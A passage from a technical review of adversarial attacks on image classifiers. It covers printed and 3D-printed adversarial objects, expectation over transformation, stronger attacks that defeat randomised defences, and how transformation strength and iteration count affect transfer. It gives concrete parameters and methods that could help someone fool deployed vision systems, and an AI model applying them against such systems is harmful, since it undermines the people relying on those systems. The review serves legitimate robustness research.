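$C$ is 1 if the classifier gives an image its true label and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the images that the classifier got right before the attack but not after it, and the numerator counts those that it gets right again after the transformation. If an attack fools the classifier on 80 images that it had labeled correctly, and photographing the adversarial versions restores the correct label on 20, the destruction rate is 25%. A transformation that made every image unrecognizable to the classifier would restore no correct labels and have a rate of 0%, so the rate means little without the accuracy on clean images after the same transformation.

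Printing and photographing the examples gave these destruction rates at a budget of 16:

| Attack | Randomly chosen images | Preselected images |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Iterative | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 72.2% | 87.5% |

For the last column, the researchers kept only images that the classifier got right before the attack and got wrong afterwards with at least 80% confidence. For both iterative attacks, these images survived less often than random ones, although they should have been the attacker's best candidates. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks often reach high confidence by relying on precise pixel values, which the camera disturbs. Each test used only 102 images, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

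The study also applied simpler changes to 1,000 images. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of those aimed at the least likely class. Blur, noise and JPEG compression were more damaging, undoing up to 80–90% of iterative examples. On this evidence, an attacker who can model only a few effects should start with blur and compression. The study did not test rotation or scale separately.

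### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the expected transformations into the attack itself. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for an image $x'$ that the classifier assigns to a chosen label $y^*$ on average over a whole distribution:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Theta(z)}\Big[\log P\big(y^*\mid\mathcal{T}(x';\theta)\big)-\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(\mathcal{T}(x';\theta))-\mathrm{LAB}(\mathcal{T}(x;\theta))\big\|_2\Big].$$

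The first term rewards a high probability for the chosen label. The second penalises visible change, and the weight λ sets the balance between them. LAB is a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive. The penalty compares the two images after the transformation, because the classifier receives them in that form.

The attacker cannot compute the expectation exactly, so he draws new transformation values at each step and averages the gradients, as in the transfer attacks described earlier. For three-dimensional objects, the image $x$ is the coloured texture on the surface, and the transformation renders a view of the object. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views per step. Because rendering is slow, they reused up to 32 views from the previous step and drew at least 8 new ones.

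They drew each parameter independently from these ranges, uniformly except for the noise itself. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a brightness change of 0.05 is about 13 on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

| Parameter | Flat image | Simulated 3D object | Printed 3D object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | scale 0.9 to 1.4 | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | −22.5 to 22.5 degrees | any | any |
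| Translation | anywhere within the frame | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Brightness, added | −0.05 to 0.05 | not listed | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | not listed | not listed | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each colour channel, added | not listed | not listed | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel, multiplied | not listed | not listed | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 | not listed | 0 to 0.1 |

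On 1,000 flat adversarial images, the classifier chose the attacker's label under 96.4% of transformations drawn randomly from the first column. It chose that label for only 0.01% of transformed clean images, so the transformations alone do not explain the result. The transformations did cause some ordinary errors, and the classifier recognised only 70.0% of the transformed clean images.

The average for 200 simulated objects was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, so some objects did much worse than others. An average can also hide particular angles at which an example always fails. An alternative is to optimise for the worst-case transformation.

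The researchers then printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each while walking around them. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong class in 16, and correctly in 2. For a baseball designed to be labelled as an espresso, the counts were 59, 31 and 10. Two objects are too few to estimate a general success rate, but these results show that rough ranges can be good enough for real photographs.

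### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

Suppose an attacker can change an image by a total of 12 units, and a two-class classifier relies on different pixels at tilts of 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees. If the attacker uses $u$ of these units on the pixels for one tilt, the wrong class has a probability of $1/(1+e^{3.5-u})$ at that tilt, and the attack succeeds there if this exceeds 0.5. The camera will tilt by only 0, 10 or 20 degrees.

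| Tilts included in the attack | Units spent on each | Probability at 0, 10 and 20 degrees | Tilts at which it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1.00, 0.03, 0.03 | 1 of 3 |
| 0, 10, 20 | 4 | 0.62, 0.62, 0.62 | 3 of 3 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | 3 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.38 | 0 of 3 |

With the narrow range, the attacker puts far more of his budget than he needs into one tilt and nothing into the others. With the wide range, he puts a quarter of it into 30 degrees, a tilt that never occurs, and the attack fails at every tilt. He could have kept the other three tilts by splitting the budget 4, 4, 4 and 0, but the even split scores higher on the EOT objective. Its average log-probability is −0.97, compared with −1.24, because the logarithm of a probability near zero is very negative. Real perturbations can work at several neighbouring tilts at once, so their success would decline less abruptly.

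Athalye and colleagues report the same trade-off without measuring it in detail. An example needs a smaller perturbation to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees than to survive rotation, translation and rescaling together. At the extreme, no example can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. EOT also doesn't guarantee that an example will survive transformations outside the chosen distribution. The colour ranges for printed objects are wide partly because colour accuracy varied between prints. The researchers predicted that a better printer, or a more precise model of its errors, would have allowed a fainter perturbation.

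### Breaking defences that transform their inputs

An attacker knows more about the transformations a randomised defence applies than about those a camera introduces. Tests usually assume that the attacker knows the defence's exact distribution of transformations, but not the values it will draw next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) became the standard way to attack such defences, but a weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is.

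In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) re-evaluated BaRT, a 2019 defence that applies many random transformations in sequence. Its designers had tested it by training a small network to imitate each transformation and backpropagating through the imitation. BaRT's accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, was 52.3% under that attack, but 25.2% when Sitawarin and colleagues used exact gradients wherever they existed. The imitation networks were poor partly because each output pixel depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so they could not reproduce a crop, which moves pixels much further.

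The researchers then tried to build the strongest defence of this type. It makes 20 copies of each image, applies a random sequence of transformations to each, and averages the predicted probabilities. It randomly chooses each transformation's type, whether to apply it and, where adjustable, its strength. Starting with 33 types, the researchers used automated search to find the settings that gave the highest accuracy under attack. The final version for Imagenette kept 18 types and drew 14 for each copy. This table gives the accuracy of that version and of one tuned for CIFAR-10. The researchers combined EOT with AutoAttack, a widely used suite of four attacks.

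| Attack | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| Standard EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

Standard EOT averages the losses of the individual copies, whereas the defence averages their predictions before choosing a label. The new attack averages the classifier's raw scores first, $F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i f(\mathcal{T}(x^{adv};\theta_i))$, and then maximises $\max_{k\ne y}F_k-F_y$, the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, a technique from transfer attacks, and combines several momentum terms with different decay factors. All three changes mattered. Accuracy fell to 23% with only the new momentum, and to 51% with the other two changes but no momentum.

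Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower gradient variance. For a smooth, convex problem, the error after $T$ steps is of order $1/T+\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient estimate. When $\sigma$ is large, the second term dominates, and halving the error takes about four times as many steps. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the formula is only a guide, but the stronger attacks did have lower variance.

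The standard attack drew a new order of transformations for every copy. In an experiment that changed very little else, using one order for all copies within a step cut the defence's accuracy from 70.8% to 51.4%, although the variance fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. The researchers measured variance on gradient signs, which are +1 or −1, so it equals 1 minus the squared average sign. The squared average therefore doubled, from about 0.03 to 0.06. However, variance may not fully explain the drop in accuracy. Raising the number of copies from 5 to 20 should also reduce variance, but at 200 steps this left accuracy under standard EOT at about 75%. With the new loss, the same increase lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 62.5%.

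Other random defences are so weak that EOT is unnecessary. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, attacked a classifier that rotates each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees. The attack succeeded on every image, both with ten steps of five samples each and with fifty steps of one sample each. When they repeated published attacks on five defences without using EOT, every attack succeeded at least 96% of the time. Against random resizing and padding, 200 gradients were enough, whereas the published attack had used 30,000. Iterative attacks already average over random draws across steps, so extra samples per step help only when the defence is random enough to make single gradients uninformative.

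Adding randomness creates another problem, because the classifier must be trained to handle it. Gao and colleagues show this with two classes of numbers, centred on −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1. By their formulas, if an attacker can shift a number by 0.5, a classifier that uses the sign keeps 82.2% of its correct answers. Adding random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 raises this to 85.7% but lowers ordinary accuracy from 84.1% to 71.1%. Adjusting the classifier for the noise's mean raises ordinary accuracy to 76.0%, but the share of correct answers that survive attack falls to 83.9%. If the adjusted classifier then takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the number, it becomes equivalent to the original classifier and is just as vulnerable to attack.

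### Later evidence on random defences

Randomness may still protect a model simply because the attacker cannot predict the draw. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, studied a defence that adds noise to an image and uses a generative model to remove it. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 71.9% under an ordinary iterative attack and 59.3% with EOT, but only 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same random draws. Perturbations made for two different fixed draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. With EOT, the correlation with the best perturbation for the test draw was still only 0.17. Liu and Wei call EOT a transfer attack because it optimises over some draws and must succeed on another. Sitawarin and colleagues had made a similar comparison.

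An attacker could achieve the result behind the 23.7% only by predicting the draw. Liu and Wei treat that figure as the defence's genuine robustness and attribute the rest to randomness hiding useful gradients. Whether the rest counts as protection depends partly on how often the attacker can try. If an example succeeds on 10% of independent draws, submitting it 20 times gives an 88% chance of at least one success. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that randomness can increase vulnerability in deployment, and that deterministic versions of three random defences, including one based on diffusion, were about as robust as the originals. The second finding conflicts with Liu and Wei's large drop, though the two studies used different attacks.

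Some newer defences are designed to make gradients differ. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) trains a set of small image filters to have dissimilar gradients and reports 74.3% accuracy for one network under AutoAttack, in a test where the attacker did not know about the filters. Dissimilar gradients also made standard EOT weak in the 2022 study, so a high score under EOT would need checking with stronger attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes another random defence, acknowledges that its results with EOT and AutoAttack's mode for random defences are not a worst-case bound. *MOAT* (2026) uses random resizing against attacks that slow a model down, and relies partly on the extra computation EOT requires. Gao and colleagues' result casts doubt on that reasoning, although they tested attacks on accuracy, not speed.

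### No known distribution for transfer

A transfer attack on an unfamiliar model uses the same averaging, but no camera or defence determines the range. An attacker might rotate copies by up to 24 degrees without expecting the target to receive tilted images. A range wider than any variation in the target's inputs could therefore help, although it wasted part of the budget in the camera example.

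*The Scissors Effect* (2026) models the surrogate's gradient as a useful direction plus noise. In this model, averaging over random resizing reduces the noise but also distorts the useful direction, so resizing can help when the gradient is noisy and hurt when it is already clean. Small shifts centred on zero mostly cancel out, so they cause little distortion. The best range therefore depends on the surrogate's gradients and can't be chosen from a list of viewing conditions alone.

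One attack can also have both aims, surviving the camera and fooling an unknown model. Kurakin and colleagues showed several printed examples to a phone app that used a different classifier from the one they had attacked, and the app mislabelled them. They reported no success rate for the app. An attacker in that position could use the viewing conditions to set the range for the camera's transformations, but would need another basis for choosing any transformations added to fool the unknown model.

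## How strength, iterations and surrogate interact

Most of the defaults described so far come from attacks of about ten iterations. Liang and Pun varied both the number of iterations and the transformation strength, and found that the best strength for a short run is often too weak for a long one. They tested five transformations, each controlled by a single setting, $z$.

| Transformation | Meaning of $z$ | Values tested |
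|---|---|---|
| Translation | largest shift, across and down | 20 to 220 pixels, in steps of 40 |
| Rotation | largest angle | 10 to 160 degrees, in steps of 30 |
| Resizing | smallest scale | 0.1 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1 |
| Noise | largest change to each element | 0.02 to 0.50, in steps of 0.02 |
| Block shuffling | cuts along each side | 2 to 10, in steps of 1 |

For each setting, the momentum attack ran for between 2 and 500 iterations with a budget of 16/255. Each iteration count was a separate run with its own step size, from 8/255 for 2 iterations to 0.032/255 for 500.

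Adversarial examples crafted on ResNet-50 were tested on Wide-ResNet-50, which has wider layers, and on PoolFormer, which is built like a transformer but uses pooling instead of attention. Examples crafted on ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, were tested on Xception, a convolutional network, and on XCiT, another transformer. The success rates are averages over two random seeds.

### Noise leads early and falls behind

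The table gives the best setting of each transformation, and its success rate, for examples crafted on ResNet-50 and tested on Wide-ResNet-50.

| Transformation | Best setting, 2 iterations | Success | Best setting, 500 iterations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.22 | 76.0% | 0.20 | 88.5% |
| Rotation | 100 degrees | 69.7% | 160 degrees | 97.4% |
| Translation | 60 pixels | 68.7% | 220 pixels | 98.0% |
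| Resizing | 0.6 | 68.1% | 0.1 | 90.3% |

Of these four transformations, noise leads by more than six points after two iterations but comes last after 500, 1.8 points behind resizing and 9.5 behind translation. Someone who compared the four only at two iterations would have chosen noise, even though it improves least with more iterations.

The difference may come from how much of the range a single copy covers. A noisy copy has a separate random value for every element of the image, so it is a fair sample of the noise, while a rotated copy has only one angle. In two iterations the attacker samples only a few angles, and the perturbation may overfit to them, whereas 500 iterations cover the range thoroughly. Liang and Pun did not test this explanation.

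### Stronger settings for longer runs

Liang and Pun also give the best setting at each run length. Where two settings tied, the table shows both.

| Transformation | Surrogate and target | 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, pixels | ResNet-50 to Wide-ResNet-50 | 60 | 140 | 140 | 180 | 220 |
| Translation, pixels | ViT-S/16 to XCiT | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| Rotation, degrees | ResNet-50 to Wide-ResNet-50 | 100 | 100 | 130 | 130, 160 | 160 |
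| Rotation, degrees | ViT-S/16 to XCiT | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Resizing, smallest scale | ResNet-50 to Wide-ResNet-50 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Resizing, smallest scale | ViT-S/16 to XCiT | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Noise | ResNet-50 to Wide-ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Noise | ViT-S/16 to XCiT | 0.16 | 0.18, 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Translation follows the trend most clearly. Noise hardly follows it with ResNet-50, and the best rotation with ViT-S/16 stays at 40 degrees regardless of the number of iterations. For block shuffling, the best number of cuts was 3 or 4 at two iterations and between 3 and 7 at 500.

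If the strength is badly chosen, extra iterations can fail to improve the attack. With ViT-S/16 as surrogate and XCiT as target, resizing to no less than 0.9 of the original size succeeded on 57.0% of images after two iterations and 55.9% after 500. With a minimum scale of 0.5, success rose from 59.9% to 71.2% over the same iterations. The gap between the two settings grew from 2.9 to 15.3 percentage points.

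For three transformations, the best settings for ResNet-50 against Wide-ResNet-50 at 500 iterations were the strongest that Liang and Pun tried: 220 pixels, 160 degrees and a scale of 0.1. Success was still rising at these settings, so the true optimum could be stronger than any they tested.

The best setting also depends on the target model. With ViT-S/16 as surrogate and 100 iterations, the best translation range was 220 pixels against Xception and 60 against XCiT. The best noise level was about 0.3 against Xception at every iteration count and never above 0.22 against XCiT. An attacker who doesn't know the target can't find the best setting from such curves, because they require success rates on that target.

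Each attack kept the same range from start to finish, so the results support using a wider range throughout a long run. Whether to widen the range as a run progresses was not tested. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), which introduced the L2T attack, varied the transformation within a run. In a test with three iterations and one transformation in each, the best sequence was to shuffle, rotate and shuffle again. This suggests that order can matter, but the test did not involve steadily increasing strength.

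### Why success rises and then falls

At every run length, success generally rises with transformation strength up to a point and then declines. Such a curve is almost unavoidable, because it appears whenever some intermediate strength beats both extremes. At zero strength the attack reduces to plain momentum, and at extreme strength the surrogate can no longer recognise the object, so its gradient is of little use.

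The same shape appears for a single image. Liang and Pun crafted adversarial examples from it on ResNet-50 with 500 iterations and different noise levels, then recorded the probability that DenseNet-161 gave to the true label. That probability was 98.5% for the clean image and 36.2% at a noise level of 0.02. It fell to 4.2% at 0.14, rose to 9.8% at 0.18, fell again to 5.5% at 0.22 and reached 39.6% at 0.42. The best noise level for this image is lower than the best for the whole set against Wide-ResNet-50.

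Some surrogates do not follow the pattern. *The Scissors Effect* measured how random resizing changed the success of ten-iteration attacks on CIFAR-10, using four ordinary surrogates and nine trained on adversarial examples. The table shows the average change in percentage points compared with no resizing.

| Smallest scale | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogates | −3.85 | −0.45 | −0.68 | −2.68 | −5.08 | −6.92 |
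| Adversarially trained surrogates | −7.67 | −7.19 | −7.02 | −7.20 | −7.74 | −8.12 |

As resizing increases from none to the strongest setting, average attack success with the ordinary surrogates falls, recovers and falls again, so the mildest resizing, a shrink of one pixel, is worse than a slightly stronger one. With the adversarially trained surrogates, attacks work best without resizing, and when it is used, its range makes little difference. Individual networks vary around these averages. At a scale of 0.9, DenseNet-121, an ordinary network, gained 1.64 points, while ResNet-18 lost 3.16.

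CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels a side, and resizing works much better on the larger images of ImageNet, but the contrast between surrogates remains. The same study generated examples on versions of ResNet-50 adversarially trained with different perturbation budgets, as well as on an ordinary version, and tested them on Swin-B, a vision transformer. Resizing raised the score by 13.0 points for the ordinary version. It reduced the score by 5.5 points for the version trained with a budget of 0.5/255, by 12.5 points at 2/255 and by 6.6 points at 8/255. Against a second target, the reduction was clear only at budgets of 2/255 and above.

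*GADT* (2024) suggests that simpler networks such as VGG-16 may need only mild transformations, unlike more complex ones. The ResNet-50 versions all have the same architecture, so complexity cannot explain the differences among them.

### Why longer runs can use wider ranges

A wider transformation range makes the copies' gradients less alike, so the attacker needs more copies for a reliable average. Longer runs provide more copies. With 20 per step, 2 iterations draw 40 transformation values and 500 iterations draw 10,000. Momentum carries forward the gradients from earlier draws, so all the draws contribute to the average.

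A small model shows how this could move the best strength. Suppose the value of a range $z$ to the attacker, after $n$ draws in total, is

$$V(z,n)=az-bz^2-\frac{c}{n}z^2.$$

The first term is the benefit of variety. The second is the harm from distorting the object, which no amount of averaging removes, and the third is the random error, which shrinks as draws accumulate. Setting the derivative with respect to $z$ to zero gives the best range:

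$$z^*=\frac{a}{2(b+c/n)}.$$

With the invented values $a=10$, $b=1$ and $c=40$, the best range is 2.5 after 40 draws, 4.2 after 200 and almost 5 after 10,000. It grows quickly at first, then levels off at $a/(2b)=5$. If $c$ is small, as it might be for noise, the best range barely changes with the number of draws. The model reproduces the growth for translation and the flat results for noise, but it was designed with those results already known.

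Some evidence about ensembles supports the idea that long runs help by adding variety. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) distinguishes the number of models an attack uses in each iteration from the number it uses over the whole run, and reports that increasing either improves transfer until the gains level off. However, its models are distinct networks rather than one surrogate with different transformations.

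More iterations do not help every attack. According to *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), attacks that accumulate gradients, including plain momentum, gain nothing from longer runs because too many accumulated gradients harm transfer. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) combined momentum with random resizing and translation, using Inception v3 as the surrogate. Going from 10 to 50 iterations raised success against undefended models by 6.9% on average. Success against defended models first rose and then fell, which the paper attributes to overfitting. The decline of mild resizing on ViT-S/16 is consistent with this explanation, since the resized copies are nearly identical.

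Changing the number of iterations also changes the step size, the number of draws and the length of the momentum sum. Liang and Pun's experiment does not separate these effects. Isolating the effect of the number of draws would require holding the steps fixed, varying only the number of copies, and measuring the strength curves again.

### The Concentric Decay Model

Liang and Pun's explanation extends the idea of model augmentation. They call an augmented model plausible if it behaves like networks people actually train. In their view, a perturbation that fools plausible models should transfer, and implausible models contribute only noise.

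To say where the plausible models are, they measure distance from the surrogate by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. With $f_k(x)$ for the probability that the surrogate gives to class $k$, the distance for a range $z$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;\theta\sim\Theta(z)}\left[\sum_k f_k(x)\log\frac{f_k(x)}{f_k(\mathcal{T}(x;\theta))}\right].$$

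For example, if the surrogate gives a clean image probabilities of 0.8 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.1 for truck, and gives the rotated image 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence for that image is about 0.12. Identical outputs would give zero. Liang and Pun estimated the average from 50 clean images for each setting.

The "concentric decay" model assumes that plausible models are densest near the surrogate and become sparser evenly in all directions. Choosing $z$ sets a boundary at distance $k$ from the surrogate. If $k is small, the boundary excludes many plausible models that could have made the perturbation more general. A larger $k$ includes more of them, but eventually also includes so many implausible models that their noise outweighs the benefit. Success therefore peaks at an intermediate $k$.

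To explain the effect of iterations, Liang and Pun also assume that the perturbation gradually adapts to the average weakness of all the models inside the boundary. In a short run it adapts only partly, and a wide boundary covers too many models for so few iterations, so a narrower one works better. A long run can make use of the wider boundary. They suggest that surrogates differ because plausible models are distributed differently around each one.

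### Prediction or redescription

Nobody has measured the density of plausible models. Liang and Pun infer from the rise and fall in success rates that this density declines, then use the decline to explain the same success rates. They do measure divergence, and their results confirm that stronger transformations change the surrogate's outputs more, but almost any account would imply that. The three-term formula above gives the same peak and outward drift without using the idea of plausible models.

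In a stricter version of the model, the peak depends on distance alone. The best noise level and the best rotation for a given surrogate, target and run length should then have similar divergences, and the peaks should move outward together as runs get longer. Liang and Pun plot the divergence for each transformation but do not specify a value at which success should peak. Their results for ResNet-50 against Wide-ResNet-50 do not fit the strict version well. Between 100 and 500 iterations, the best translation range grew from 180 to 220 pixels, while the best noise level fell from 0.24 to 0.20. The fall in noise level is only two steps of the grid and could be chance. The difference in peak success between the two transformations at 500 iterations, 98.0% against 88.5%, is harder to dismiss, and suggests that the direction in which a transformation moves the surrogate matters as well as the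 distance.

Distance from the surrogate's output is also a doubtful test of plausibility. Suppose another transformation of the cat picture gives 0.6 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.3 for truck. Its divergence is 0.12, the same as for the rotation. But trained networks often confuse cats with dogs and seldom confuse them with trucks, so the rotated copy resembles a real network and this one does not. The KL divergence is the same for both because it compares each copy only with the surrogate. A direct test would check whether the transformed surrogate's mistakes and gradients are similar to those of independently trained networks.

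The model also does not explain the strong dependence on the target, because its rings are centred on the surrogate and are the same for every target. With ViT-S/16 as the surrogate and 100 iterations, the best translation range differed by a factor of more than three between two targets. Placing the targets in different regions could account for this difference, but the density would then no longer depend on distance alone.

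*The Scissors Effect* attributes the effect of resizing to a balance between bias and variance, and measures both, so its explanation can be tested. Averaging over 20 resized copies cut the variance of ResNet-50's gradient to about 6% of its level without resizing. For a version trained adversarially at 4/255, the variance rose to 138%, since there was little noise to remove and resizing added its own. The average gradient moved by about the same amount in both cases. The results for one surrogate contradict the explanation. For the ResNet-50 trained at 8/255, resizing cut the variance to about 3% but still lowered the success rate.

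The study also used constants from its theory to predict whether resizing would help seven new surrogates, but the predictions were right for only two. A simpler rule, based on whether the gradient keeps its direction when tiny noise is added to the image, predicted the correct sign of the effect for all seven on ImageNet. These predictions were fixed before the attacks ran. On CIFAR-100, where resizing had almost no effect, the rule was right for three of seven surrogates. The Concentric Decay Model has not been tested in a comparable way. It would pass such a test if someone could measure the divergence of an untried transformation and correctly predict its best strength.

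### Augmentation in hypothesis space

A related account appeared earlier in 2025. Guo, Liu and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, also treat a transformed surrogate as a neighbouring model, but they define distance by performance. The hypothesis space is the set of all functions that turn an image into class scores. For each function $h$ they take the expected loss $F(h)$ over the data, and define

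$$d(h_1,h_2)=|F(h_1)-F(h_2)|.$$

If the surrogate and the targets all have an expected loss below some small value $a$, any two of them are less than $a$ apart. The targets therefore lie in a neighbourhood of the surrogate, and an attacker can try to reach them by sampling that neighbourhood.

The argument is valid, but the distance is very coarse. Two networks with the same average loss are at distance zero even if one fails only on cats and the other only on trucks, whereas the KL divergence between them would be above zero. Calling the target a neighbour in this sense means only that it classifies about as well as the surrogate, which is what Lin and colleagues required of loss-preserving transformations.

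Because their accounts differ, Liang and Pun look for a single best strength boundary, while Guo and colleagues spread their samples over several. Guo and colleagues stack one to four basic operations, sampling each depth equally. They also add noise with radii of 0.5 to 3.0 times the perturbation budget, also sampled equally. They prove that the distance from the surrogate is at most proportional to the size of the noise, provided the surrogate's output changes at a limited rate, but they have no such guarantee for the stacked operations. Their largest noise radius is about 0.19 on a scale of 0 to 1, close to the levels of 0.20 to 0.24 that worked best for ResNet-50 against Wide-ResNet-50.

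Guo and colleagues used ten iterations for all their main image results, which helps isolate the effect of drawing more samples. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a vision transformer as the target, success was 58.7% with 26 gradients per step, 71.2% with 101 and 76.3% with 901. It levelled off at around 20 samples each of noise and of operations. The attack gained 17.6 points from extra samples alone, with no change in the number or size of the steps. This supports the view that long runs help partly through better averaging, although Guo and colleagues did not examine whether the best strength changed with the number of samples.

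Sampling more neighbours did not always help. In experiments on 3D point clouds, attacks on one target, Point-PN, became less successful as the number of samples grew. Point-PN's design differs greatly from that of the other networks, so the surrogate's behaviour on neighbouring samples may have poorly predicted Point-PN's.

### Defaults chosen at ten iterations

A default strength tuned at ten iterations can be reasonable for a ten-iteration attack but may be too weak for a longer one. For resizing in attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to Wide-ResNet-50, the best minimum scale fell from 0.4 at 10 iterations to 0.1 at 500, which allows stronger resizing, whereas a noise level chosen at 10 would have needed almost no adjustment. When Liang and Pun re-tuned four published attacks, the best settings for ResNet-50 also tended to increase with the number of iterations. But the 40-degree rotation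 range for ViT-S/16 would have worked well at every run length, so increasing the strength automatically with the number of iterations would be a mistake.

Comparisons between kinds of transformation have the same limitation. If two attacks are within a few points of each other at ten iterations, their order at 100 is uncertain, and the one with more varied copies may do better in the longer run. A tester who can run 500 iterations should repeat the comparison at that length, with several strengths for each attack. At 20 copies per step, that run takes 10,000 gradients per image, slightly more than the 9,010 that Guo and colleagues' largest configuration uses in ten iterations. Before settling on a longer run, it is therefore worth trying fewer iterations with more copies per step, using the same total number of gradients.

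## Selecting the transformation with the lowest loss

Instead of drawing transformation values at random from a range, an attacker can use the surrogate's loss to choose them. One rule is to try several candidate values on the current adversarial example, find the one under which the example fools the surrogate least, and then change the example to raise the loss there. With $C$ for the set of candidates, the attacker selects

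$$\theta_t=\arg\min_{\theta\in C}\,J\big(f(\mathcal{T}(x_t^{adv};\theta)),y\big)$$

and computes the gradient under that transformation alone. Repeating the two operations approximates a max-min problem:

$$\max_{x'}\ \min_{\theta\in C}\ J\big(f(\mathcal{T}(x';\theta)),y\big).$$

The max-min objective depends only on the lowest loss across the transformations. Expectation over transformation maximises the average loss, so a very high loss under one transformation can make up for a low loss under another.

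Testing a candidate requires only a forward pass through the surrogate. A backward pass, which produces the gradient, usually takes about twice as long. With seven candidates, selecting one and computing its gradient therefore takes about as long as nine forward passes, compared with about 21 for averaging the gradients of all seven.

Suppose the candidates are rotations of 0, 9 and 18 degrees. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the losses are cross-entropy.

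| Rotation | True-label probability | Loss | Probability after one update | Loss after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| 9 degrees | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 18 degrees | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The attacker picks 18 degrees, where the surrogate still gives the true label a probability of 0.90. The update raises the loss there to 0.80 and slightly lowers it at 0 and 9 degrees. The loss is now lowest at 9 degrees, so the next update uses that angle. The small drop at 0 degrees barely weakens the attack, because the surrogate still gives the true label a probability of only 0.12 there.

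### Why averaging neglects some copies

The usual loss function gives a reason to expect this rule to help. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each class and then converts the logits to probabilities. If $p$ is the probability of the true class $y$, the cross-entropy loss is $J=-\log p$, and its derivative with respect to the true-class logit is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y}=-(1-p).$$

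At $p=0.9$ the derivative has size 0.1, and at $p=0.1$ it has size 0.9. In a plain average, the copy that already fools the surrogate therefore has nine times as much influence on the true-class logit as the copy that does not. The same factor appears in the gradient for the pixels:

$$\nabla_x J=(1-p)\sum_{k\ne y}\frac{p_k}{1-p}\,\nabla_x(z_k-z_y).$$

The sum is a weighted average of the changes that would raise each wrong class relative to the true one, scaled by $1-p$. The size of the sum also varies between copies, so the ratio for the pixels need not be exactly nine. But the imbalance can be severe. If 19 copies have $p=0.1$ and one has $p=0.9$, the last copy contributes only about 0.6% of the total weight.

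Because the momentum attack normalises only after averaging, it leaves this imbalance in place. To remove it, the attacker has to normalise each copy's gradient before averaging. Yuan, Zhang and Shan (2021), in *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack*, do this in an attack that learns which transformations to combine. The factor $1-p$ then cancels out and every copy has the same weight. For the three rotations above, if the copies differ only in $p$, the weights are:

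| Rotation | Plain average | Average of normalised gradients | Lowest-loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 60% | 33% | 0% |
| 9 degrees | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| 18 degrees | 7% | 33% | 100% |

The copy selected by the lowest-loss rule has a small gradient, which would have little weight in a plain average. Normalisation scales this gradient up to full length, so if the rule beats a plain average, part of the gain may come from the rescaling. An average of normalised gradients would be a better baseline, because it corrects the imbalance in gradient size without selecting a copy.

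The argument applies to untargeted attacks. In a targeted attack with cross-entropy, the factor is 1 minus the probability of the attacker's chosen label, so the copies furthest from success already have the most weight.

### The max-min attack

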